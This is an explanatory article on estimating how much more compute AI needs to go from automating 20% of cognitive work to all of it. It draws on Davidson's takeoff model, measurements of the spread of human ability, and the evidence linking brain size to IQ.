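# Estimating the gap from partial to full automation from human ability and game-playing AI

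## What is the gap from partial to full automation, and how is it measured?

The gap from partial to full automation is the distance between artificial intelligence (AI) that could do part of the thinking people do for a living and AI that could do all of it. The starting point is usually set at 20% of that work. If the gap is short, governments and companies would have little time to react to early signs of trouble, and the technology would have little time to spread beyond whoever built it first.

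Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives the best-known estimate of the gap. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that matches people, largely by comparison with the brain, and from that worked out a likely date. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that can do 20% of the work, and simulated how quickly developers would get from there to full automation, with partly capable AI speeding up the research. His best guess was that training AI capable of full automation takes 10,000 times as much computing as training AI at the 20% threshold, after adjusting for better software.

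Forecasters call this period "takeoff" and its length in years the "takeoff time". The term can be confusing because Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses it for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level.

### Counting the distance in computing

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and developers use FLOP to measure the computing that goes into training an AI. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is a rate, such as the speed of a chip.) When Davidson was drafting his report, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000.

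Raw FLOP understate progress because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Effective compute corrects for this. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Davidson measures that gain relative to 2020 software. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP.

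An AI's training requirement is the effective compute needed to train it to a stated ability. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between two such requirements. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a weaker AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP and an AI that can do everything needs 10³⁶, so the gap is 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

All this assumes that some amount of computing, however large, would have been enough for full automation with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. If full automation needs an invention that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the gap can't be measured in OOMs.

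### What counts as doing the work

The gap ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI could be one system or many narrower ones working together. "Cognitive task" and "readily" have fairly exact meanings here.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This takes in much more than office work. A plumber's grip on the wrench falls outside it, but looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding each next move fall inside. Davidson weights every task by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

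weight of a task = total pay people earned while doing that task ÷ total pay people earned

Someone who earns $40 an hour and spends ten hours a week on email adds $400 a week to the total for email. So "20% of cognitive tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of the pay, regardless of their share of the hours. Fixing the year matters because a task's share of the economy tends to shrink once machines make it cheap. The drawback is that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and AI will create new ones.

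AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and reorganisation needed to use it, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. For example, an AI might write good presentations, but only from a plan in a special format. If producing that format means reorganising how the whole office works, the AI can't readily perform the task. The one-year limit therefore means that AI must be more capable to reach the 20% mark, which makes the gap smaller than it would be if firms had decades to adapt.

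Performing a task is also different from automating it. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would replace hardly anyone if there were only enough computing to run one copy. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could fully automate email only once it could write more than a billion equally useful emails a day. The effective FLOP gap is about training, so it runs from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Takeoff time, as Davidson finally reports it, runs from *automating* 20% of tasks to automating all of them, so it also depends on the computing available to run copies of the AI.

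In his simulations, this second requirement was rarely the bottleneck. Training an advanced AI takes so much compute that anyone who can do it can also run many copies, and his best guesses imply enough compute to run around 10 trillion AGIs by the time anyone trains the first. Running enough copies could become the bottleneck if training AGI turns out to take little compute. But the capacity to run AI agents has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

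Davidson leaves price out of the definition because of a rough calculation. A standard median estimate of the brain's computation is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A chip that rented for $1 an hour delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would match that estimate for $10 an hour. He acknowledges that the first AI to do a hard task might still be very expensive to run.

The gap is measured by what AI *could* automate, whether or not anyone actually hands the work over. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers could all delay deployment. Davidson expected actual use to lag years behind ability, provided the AI does what people intend.

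### Why the count starts at 20%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, but he has reasons for not using 5% or 50%. A few isolated successes could be enough to reach 5%. Automated driving alone might do it, without showing much about AI in general. By 50%, AI may already be close to transforming the economy, so the measurement would start after much of what people want to forecast.

The 20% starting point can also be expressed in money. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to pay for labour. At the starting point, AI could add a fifth of that half, or $10 trillion a year, if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson notes that this figure is a bit high because many jobs mix thinking with physical labour. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which he took to mean that AI could then readily automate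 less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

The gap could instead be measured by economic growth, for instance as the number of years annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Statisticians already publish growth figures, which is an advantage. But growth lags behind AI's abilities. A shortage of machines or buildings could hold output down while AI became capable of nearly everything, and a forecaster watching only the growth figures would notice that change late.

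### From distance to years

To turn a gap into a length of time, one needs the speed at which developers cross it. Three quantities multiply together to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the three growth rates add. In the example with the 6-OOM gap, spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software efficiency at 40% each, for a total of 110%. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective compute roughly triples every year (e^1.1 ≈ 3). That is a little under 0.5 OOMs a year, so 6 OOMs take about 13 years.

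Measured in OOMs, the whole calculation is one division:

takeoff time = gap ÷ average speed

Davidson's toy version assumes a gap of 4 OOMs and a speed of about 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 8 years. The 0.5 is an average over two phases. At first, developers can use a growing share of the world's AI chips for their largest run, and effective compute rises by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once that share hits a ceiling, growth drops to about 0.4 OOMs a year. The larger share covers roughly one OOM of the gap, while better chips, better software and a larger total supply of computing cover the other three at 0.4 a year. Halving the gap to 2 OOMs therefore cuts the time by more than half, to two to three years, because the larger share still covers one of them.

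The toy version leaves out AI's help in building better AI. That help is the main thing Davidson's full simulation adds, and the main reason it gives a shorter gap, about five years with his best-guess inputs.

The speeds have also changed since 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the cost of training growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. In OOMs that is 0.54 plus 0.17, or 0.71, which closely matches the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI gives for growth in the training compute of frontier language models. The periods differ somewhat, so the close match is partly luck. Software progress is much harder to estimate. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Adding that one OOM brings the total speed to about 1.7 OOMs a year, so a 4-OOM gap would take a little over two years to cross.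 Using the ends of the software interval gives a range from under two years to four.

That division is somewhat doubtful. Davidson guessed his 4 OOMs while assuming that software efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, and the OOMs in his gap may not be the same OOMs that Epoch AI now counts. Effective compute is also hard to define. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the value of a better algorithm depends on the size of the run, no single multiplier converts FLOP into effective FLOP.

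The speed also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict unseen code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Prediction error is not effective compute, so the result does not translate directly into OOMs, but it does make a constant speed look like a poor assumption.

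### Why forecasters borrow the evidence

Records of past training runs can be used to estimate how fast the gap will be crossed, though such estimates are disputed, but not how large it is. The gap is a ratio of two quantities, and one of them can't be measured until someone trains an AI that does all cognitive work. The lower end is also hard to measure in practice, because it depends on what share of all paid cognitive work AI can readily perform. Davidson grants that measures like his are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of his draft compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought it worth doing as a baseline to argue with and check against events.

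Forecasters looked for cases where ability varies alongside something they can measure. People differ in test scores and brain size, so a forecaster can estimate how much extra brain size goes with how much extra skill. Chimpanzees and humans allow a similar comparison between species. Go programs have surpassed the best human players, and their developers published how playing strength varied with training. Davidson used all of these, along with comparisons between successive language models, but described the evidence as weak. He thought a gap of anywhere from about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) was plausible. At an illustrative rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing it would take between 2 and 16 years.

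*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, lets users set the requirements for full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups *GATE* with Davidson's model because both need an estimate of how much more compute it takes to automate 100% of tasks than 20%. Its own forecast relies on trends in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which it considers better evidence by now than comparisons with the brain. But it still defines some later milestones by the difference in ability between an ordinary human researcher and the best one.

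The brain comparisons assume that differences between people translate into differences in computing. Davidson assumes, for instance, that making an AI model 10% larger improves its ability as much as a 10% larger brain improves a person's. It is an open question whether human brains and neural networks gain from size in the same way.

The game comparisons are informative only if AI's progress in one skill resembles its progress across all work. The reviewer doubted this, pointing out that AI had already passed the best humans in many domains while barely starting on others, and asked Davidson to "explain what one has to do with the other". Davidson was aware of the problem and concedes in a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that most of the evidence for a small gap treats intelligence as a single scale, on which an AI is simply higher or lower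 than a person. Calculators don't fit on such a scale, since they multiply seven-digit numbers that hardly anyone could multiply mentally but can do almost nothing else. If AI automates the first fifth of work through similarly lopsided strengths, the remaining four fifths could be much further off than comparisons between people, or between Go programs, would indicate.

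## How wide is the range of human ability?

Using differences between people to estimate the gap from partial to full automation requires knowing how large those differences are, and published estimates vary widely. If the slowest learner and the greatest physicist have nearly the same ability compared with the full range of possible minds, AI that can replace weak workers should soon outdo the strongest. But AI could spend years within the human range if people span a large part of that scale.

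### From village idiot to Einstein

The best-known case for a narrow range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end of a scale of intelligence that continues well past Einstein. People usually picture the scale as running from the village idiot to Einstein, he observes. He argues that these two are close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more.

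The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky, who had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized computers, attributes the disagreement to what each of them imagined at the far end. He admits that fiction isn't evidence. The far end also matters less than the diagram suggests, because any distance looks short on a long enough line. To estimate the gap between partial and full automation, we should instead compare the distance between a weak worker and a strong one with the speed of AI progress.

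The essay makes no forecast about speed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the same comparison to make one, suggesting that AI may appear to leap from dim to brilliant because people mistake a short part of the scale for most of it. The argument is that human brains are nearly identical, so little work would be needed to turn the design of a weak one into the design of a strong one, and developers who can build AI at the lower level will therefore soon reach the upper one. Hardly anyone disputes that human brains are alike, but the inference from that similarity to fast AI progress is questionable.

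### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that human ability varies widely. On almost any task, some people can do nothing at all. Comatose people are the extreme case, but the group has the impression that ability runs fairly continuously from complete incapacity to world-champion level.

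The top also seems to be a long way above the middle. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the largest group. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Programmers supposedly vary tenfold as well, though AI Impacts notes that others dispute this. All these people were good enough to enter their field, so the whole population should vary even more. Running speed also varies widely, even though people's bodies are nearly identical. The fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

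Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Putnam organisers choose problems that most entrants can't solve, which ensures that many score zero. In a contest in adding two-digit numbers, nearly every student would score close to full marks. Laboratory output depends on equipment, seniority and colleagues as well as talent. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of the variation comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learning or separate skills.

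Probably the best reply for the narrow side comes from bob unwin9, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who lists abilities that Einstein and the village idiot share. Both learned the grammar and vocabulary of a native language as children without formal teaching. They can also work out what other people want and believe, recognise objects, and predict roughly how those objects will move. Competitive exams for adults don't test these abilities, because nearly everyone would pass. But they are a large part of paid work, and Davidson's cognitive tasks include them. A list of tasks that people find hard will therefore exaggerate how much people differ across work as a whole.

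### Measurements of the spread

The psychologist David Wechsler tried to measure the human range directly in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to Stephenson's (1936) review of the same title, Wechsler gathered about ninety sets of measurements, each covering from around 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he took the figures for the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the higher by the lower, leaving out the most extreme person at either end in case of errors.

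The ratios were small, at 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight and 2.50 for card sorting. The ratio for a test of learning was 3.81, one of the largest in the sample that Stephenson quotes. These results are the origin of a claim still made in arguments about AI, that the best and worst of 1,000 people usually differ by a factor of only two or three.

Stephenson admired the work but thought Wechsler could easily have found much larger ratios. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 applicants a year, and scores ran from 50 to 400, a ratio of eight. A longer test would have increased the ratio, because the weakest students rarely had time to finish a question, while the strongest kept adding points for as long as the exam lasted. Stephenson thought the ratio could reach the hundreds with a wide enough mix of people. He expected ratios to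 be small for physical traits but much larger for mental abilities.

Ratios are also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Wechsler's ratio for body temperature was 1.04, which matches 36.0 and 37.4 degrees Celsius. In kelvin, where zero means no heat, the same two temperatures have a ratio of about 1.005. The problem is worse for Wechsler's IQ ratio of 2.30. Modern IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15. In a normal distribution, the 2nd and 999th of 1,000 people would be roughly 2.9 SDs either side of the average, at about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, the same people would score 210 and 790, a ratio of 3.8.

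Output at work has a true zero, so its spread can be expressed as a percentage of the average. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) put the SD of workers' output at about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. The paper corrected for measurement error, which makes workers look more varied than they are, and for the narrow selection of people who hold any given job, which makes them look less varied. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

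In a complex job, someone one SD above average produces 1.48 times the average and someone one SD below produces 0.52 times, a ratio of almost three. In a simple job the ratio is about one and a half. Like Wechsler's figures, these ratios grow with the mental demands of the task. They also grow sharply when the weaker worker's output is close to zero. At two SDs either side of average in a complex job, a normal curve would give 1.96 and 0.04, a ratio of 49. The better worker's output is only about a third higher than at one SD, so nearly all of the increase in the ratio comes from the weaker worker's lower output.

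Studies that count publications, awards and other achievements find a longer upper tail. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether each sample fitted a bell curve or a power law better. In a power law, a few people can account for most of the total. For researchers, they counted each person's articles in the top five journals of a field over nine and a half years, and the power law fitted better in all 54 fields. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with about 5 expected under a bell curve.

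Aguinis later revised the power-law finding. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distribution shapes across 229 samples, and for 75% of the samples the most likely shape was one whose upper tail falls off exponentially. In the paper's example of a power law, the top tenth of people produce 99.5% of the output. In a plain exponential distribution, the top tenth would produce about a third of it, and the best person in 1,000 would produce roughly ten times as much as the median person. That ratio is close to Shockley's figure and still far higher than a bell curve would give.

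### Output is not ability

The most striking gaps are in market outcomes. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the portfolio's total value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list over 25 times as long as the median author.

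These figures don't measure differences in skill. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) explains that selling another copy of a book costs almost nothing, and that a successful author gains readers who buy the next book. A modest difference in talent or luck can therefore grow into a huge difference in sales. Scientific citations could likewise have a very long upper tail even if scientific ability does not.

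Large differences can also arise without this kind of feedback. Shockley explained the differences in his laboratories by proposing that research output is a product of several factors, an idea Gwern Branwen's website takes up in *Leaky Pipelines*. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a result, write it up and so on, and weakness at any step reduces everything that follows. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight steps will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. According to Stephenson, Wechsler thought something similar about genius, believing that a slight advantage in capacity produced vast differences in achievement.

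So Wechsler's small ratios and Shockley's large ones could both be right, which somewhat supports the view that the human range is narrow. If an AI needs only a moderate improvement in each of several component skills to go from a mediocre scientist to an excellent one, its output could rise very quickly. But the human data don't show how much computing or research a 50% improvement in each skill would take.

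### The same two people on different scales

How wide the range of human ability looks depends on the choice of measure, as one row of data from O'Boyle and Aguinis shows. They counted 25,006 authors in agriculture, who wrote an average of 1.91 papers each, with an SD of 2.54. The difference between an author with two papers, which is about average, and one with ten can be described as a factor of five or as about three SDs.

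The second author, with ten papers, has five times as many as the first and is 3.1 SDs ahead. The 460 people who wrote ten or more papers make up the top 1.8%, or one in 54. If paper counts followed a bell curve, only about one person in 1,400 would be as far above average, in SDs, as this author. The actual share is higher because the distribution is so lopsided.

Elo ratings, which chess players use, need a contest. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

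odds of winning = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose the two authors compete to publish the next paper, and each publishes at random times, one five times as often as the other. The odds are five to one, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(5), or about 280 points. If the winner is instead whoever publishes more over the full nine and a half years, the odds rise to about 135 to one and the gap to roughly 850 points.

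| Measure | Calculation | Distance between the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 10 ÷ 2 | 5 times |
| SDs | (10 − 2) ÷ 2.54 | 3.1 SDs |
| Rank | 460 ÷ 25,006 | average against the top 1.8% |
| Elo, next paper | 400 × log₁₀(5) | 280 points |
| Elo, whole period | 400 × log₁₀(135) | 850 points |

The measures differ even more for an author with 30 papers, who has 15 times as many as the average author and is 11 SDs above average, but ranks at most 1.8 percentage points above the ten-paper author. Rank hides differences at the top, while ratios become very large when the weaker person is near zero. Elo depends on how much luck affects the result. Longer matches reduce the effect of luck, so a game with long matches will spread the same players over more points than a game with short ones.

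AI Impacts gives the human range in chess ratings as about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion. The ratio of these ratings, 3.5, is meaningless, although it resembles one of Wechsler's ratios, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change it without changing any prediction. The 2,000-point difference means that the champion should beat the beginner with odds of about 100,000 to one, but not that the champion is 100,000 times as clever.

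A forecaster can choose one measure for a single task and stick to it, but general intelligence is harder to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of it would be arbitrary. One could list every kind of mental task, give each a weight and add up the scores, but someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and rank the same minds differently. This is a problem for both Yudkowsky's line and Hofstadter's objection, since both men place Einstein on a scale with no units. Davidson's weighting by 2020 pay avoids the vagueness by openly picking one set of weights, but it yields a share of paid work rather than a measure of intelligence.

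### What variation reveals about building a machine

Forecasters need to know how much more effort it takes to build a machine at the upper level than at the lower one, rather than the distance in performance itself. Davidson measures this effort in OOMs of effective compute. A fivefold difference in papers might correspond to a tenth of an OOM or to five OOMs. AI Impacts distinguishes "performance" from "development effort" and concludes that the human range is wide in performance, but that this alone is very little evidence about the pace of AI.

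Katja Grace, who co-founded the group, points out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the smartest people may simply have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design. Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can do hundreds of miles per hour while others barely move. An inventor whose own car is almost as fast as the slowest of these could still be a long way from catching up with the fastest. If the slow ones are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks, a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon because the design work is already done, but the inventor would still have to design a rocket car.

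Harmful mutations could break human brains in the same way. Each generation brings new ones while natural selection removes some of the old ones, which can produce lasting variation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each child has on average one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and that selection removes 1% of the existing ones per generation. The average then stops growing at 100 mutations per person, because 1% of 100 is one, so losses match gains. If chance alone distributes the mutations, the SD is the square root of 100, or ten, so some people will have 80 and others 120, and their thinking will differ as a result.

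That calculation predicts variation whether improving on a brain with no harmful mutations is trivial or nearly impossible. Grace uses this to limit what can be inferred from the variation. If there is at least a 50% chance that mutations alone would produce as much variation as people show, however hard it is to build better minds, then seeing the variation can at most double the odds that better minds are easy to build. This is because the probability of seeing the variation if they are easy to build cannot exceed 100%. The higher the chance that mutations suffice, the less a forecaster can learn from the variation.

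Grace notes that the argument fails if the damage done by one mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain, because variation would then carry information about that difficulty. Genetic research leaves it uncertain how much of the variation comes from harmful mutations. *Toward a molecular biology of human intelligence* reports that, in studies of whole genomes, many genes each have a tiny effect on intelligence and very few have a large one. That fits many small faults, but it would also fit a mixture of harmless variants, or variants that helped in some settings and hurt in others.

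Even if it all does, the mutation argument only removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, without giving a reason to expect a slow crossing. For that, people who think the range is wide have to turn to the history of AI. Their best evidence is that chess and Go programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. Those records measure development effort fairly directly and don't depend on how similar human brains are.

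One of Grace's readers suggested a reply for the narrow side in the comments, that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace answered that this would be strange, because the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and researchers putting great effort into AI wouldn't leave a good design broken. This was a reasonable answer in 2015, but it is less convincing now. Developers routinely get a more capable AI by training a larger version of the same basic design on more data, which means paying for more computing rather than repairing the design or inventing a new one.

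That makes the cause of human differences more important than their size. If people differ mainly because of scattered faults, AI developers can't add whatever separates the best people from the others. But if people differ partly because some brains have more of something that developers can also add, the human range could help to measure the gap. AI Impacts says that stronger conclusions might be possible if researchers knew where the variation came from. Brain size is the most obvious possible source.

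## What do brain size and IQ suggest about the gap?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. Developers can also make AI models larger, so this relationship offers a way to convert a difference in human ability into an amount of computing. Davidson tries this in his *Takeoff speeds report*, drawing largely on a document by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He calculates a gap of about 2 OOMs, or as little as half an OOM under other assumptions he finds plausible.

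### From a larger brain to a larger model

After a few hours reviewing the research, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might raise someone's IQ by about 4.5 points. He assumes that a brain's computing speed, in FLOP/s, is proportional to its volume. He also assumes that making an AI model 10% larger helps it as much as 10% more computing speed helps a person.

A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10. At 4.5 IQ points each, they add about 110 points. Davidson's intuition is that an AI comparable to someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of economic tasks, while one comparable to someone with an IQ of 155 could do practically all of them. These scores are 110 points apart, so the AI at the end of the gap is about ten times as large as the AI at the start.

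Training a model ten times as large takes more than ten times as much computing. The model does more arithmetic on each piece of training data, and it also needs more data to make good use of its size. The standard rule for how much more comes from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. Developers with a fixed computing budget get the best results if they increase model size and data in equal proportion, so:

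training compute ∝ model size × amount of data ∝ (model size)²

Under this rule, a tenfold larger model takes 100 times as much compute, which is a gap of 2 OOMs.

Davidson then varies the assumptions. A person with a larger brain doesn't get more years of experience, so a tenfold larger brain would use only ten times as much compute over a lifetime of learning. If AI training follows the same pattern, the gap is 1 OOM. The gap is also 1 OOM under the Chinchilla rule if AI only has to go from an IQ of 70 to one of 125. Those 55 points take about 12 size increases of 10%, which make the model 3.2 times as large and multiply training compute by 3.2², or about 10. With both changes, compute grows only 3.2-fold, or half an OOM.

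### How strong is the relationship?

A correlation of 0 means that brain size doesn't help to predict test scores, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The first study to use MRI scans found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students, but estimates have fallen as samples have grown. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 British adults, after adjusting for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. The intelligence test lasted only two minutes, so the scores are noisy. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to as much as 0.25.

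The largest review combines studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Because such results depend on which studies researchers include and how they combine them, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis with many different choices. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seems to have inflated the figures somewhat, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites an analysis that found 0.39 in studies with better intelligence tests.

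Turning a correlation into IQ points also requires a figure for how much brains vary. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay that uses the same evidence to estimate a gain of 2 to 6 SDs of ability per OOM of compute, puts one SD of brain size at about 12% of volume. One SD of IQ is 15 points, so:

IQ points per 10% of volume = correlation × 15 × (10 ÷ 12)

A correlation of 0.24 gives 3 points per step. Davidson's 4.5 points would need a correlation of 0.36, which is near the top of the range that Pietschnig and colleagues found. At 3 points per step, covering 110 points takes a model about 33 times as large, rather than 10 times as large, and the gap under the Chinchilla rule grows from 2 OOMs to 3.

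| IQ range | How compute grows | Gap at 4.5 points per 10% | Gap at 3 points per 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | With the square of model size | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 45 to 155 | In proportion to model size | 1 OOM | 1.5 OOMs |
| 70 to 125 | With the square of model size | 1 OOM | 1.5 OOMs |
| 70 to 125 | In proportion to model size | 0.5 OOMs | 0.8 OOMs |

These results are sensitive to the 12% figure. If one SD of brain size were 10% of volume, a correlation of 0.24 would give 3.6 points per step, and the gap in the top row would be about 2.5 OOMs.

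Volume may also be a poor measure of a brain's computing. Davidson found a study of 94 people in which an 85% larger brain had only 61% more neurons. If computing depends on the number of neurons, 10% more computing corresponds to about 13% more volume, and so to 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5. That would make the gap smaller, but Davidson left this adjustment out to be cautious.

### Does size cause the difference?

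Part of the correlation between brain size and IQ may be irrelevant, because a developer who enlarges a model gets only the benefit that comes from size itself. Ageing, for example, shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways. Redwood Research adds that harmful mutations could do the same, since someone with few of them may have a brain that is larger and also works better for its size. Nave and colleagues adjusted for age, but they acknowledge that people with larger brains may have had better schools or health care, and that mental activity may change the brain.

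Genetic evidence offers some support for a causal effect. Children inherit a largely random selection of each parent's genes, so researchers can treat the inheritance of genes that enlarge the head somewhat like a randomised experiment. Using this method, *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports that genes for a larger head in infancy are associated with higher scores on intelligence tests. The method can mislead if those genes also affect thinking in ways unrelated to size.

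Even if the whole correlation of 0.24 is causal, brain size explains only about 6% of the variation in IQ between people. The correlation also implies that people with an IQ of 155 have brains only about 11% larger than average. In Davidson's calculation, the whole increase in IQ comes from size, so going from an IQ of 100 to 155 takes a brain more than three times as large. Exceptional people evidently get most of their advantage from something other than size. If developers can find equivalent improvements that need little extra computing, the real gap could be smaller than the calculation implies, but data on brain volume can't be used to estimate how much computing those improvements would save.

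Comparing men and women also shows that features other than brain size matter. In Nave and colleagues' sample, men's brains were about 1.2 SDs larger than women's, or roughly 15% if one SD is 12%. At 4.5 IQ points per 10%, this should produce a difference of six or seven points. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports very small or no differences in average intelligence between the sexes, and suggests that other aspects of the brain's structure and connections compensate for size.

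### Stretching the relationship to a factor of ten

About 95% of people have brains within two standard deviations of the average size, or between 24% smaller and 24% larger. The largest of these brains is 1.6 times the size of the smallest, which is about five successive increases of 10%, while Davidson's calculation uses 24 such increases to reach a tenfold increase. In his published summary, he calls this "extrapolating heroically" and rounds the effect up to about 5 IQ points per 10% increase in brain size and 120 points per tenfold increase.

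Within the human range, many curves fit the data about equally well. Davidson assumes that every 10% increase in brain size adds the same number of IQ points, however large the brain already is. One could instead assume that every additional cubic centimetre adds the same number. For a brain 24% larger than average, the two assumptions predict gains of 10 and 11 points, a difference that would be hard to detect. For a brain ten times the average size, they predict gains of 110 and 405 points. Nave and colleagues also found that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, at the extremes of their sample, so it may not follow either pattern beyond the human range.

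Davidson's assumption at least includes diminishing returns, which AI models also show. Their performance usually follows a power law, and *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) points out that doubling a model's parameters (the numbers that developers adjust during training) does not double its performance. The essay also describes power laws in comparisons between species. But a similarly shaped curve isn't enough for Davidson, who needs the same increase in size to produce the same gain in ability in brains and AI models.

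Differences between individuals may be an especially unreliable guide to that gain. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *scaling laws vs individual differences* compares people to computers that each have different faults, such as chips that multiply wrongly. Averages for whole species cancel out much of this noise, so they show the effect of size more clearly.

IQ scores are also hard to convert into ability, because test makers assign them by rank so that the results follow a bell curve. An IQ of 155 means that a person ranks at about one in 8,000. Going from 85 to 100 and going from 140 to 155 are both gains of one SD, but they may not be equal gains in ability or open up the same amount of paid work. How much IQ matters also depends on the job. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman gives a correlation between IQ and job success of perhaps 0.6 or more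 for scientists and doctors, but about 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual labour. Davidson lists the relationship between IQ and output in research and other important work as a question for further study. Without an answer, choosing between the ranges 45 to 155 and 70 to 125 is mostly guesswork.

### Chimpanzees and rats

Comparing species avoids IQ scores and covers much larger differences in brain size. Davidson estimates that a human brain does about three times as much computing as a chimpanzee's, based on counts of neurons and of synapses, the connections between them. He adds another factor of three for improvements in how the human brain works, which he treats as better software. Together these make the human brain roughly ten times as capable, which gives 2 OOMs under the Chinchilla rule. If compute instead grows in proportion to lifetime learning, and chimpanzees and humans learn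 for about equally long, the estimate is 1 OOM.

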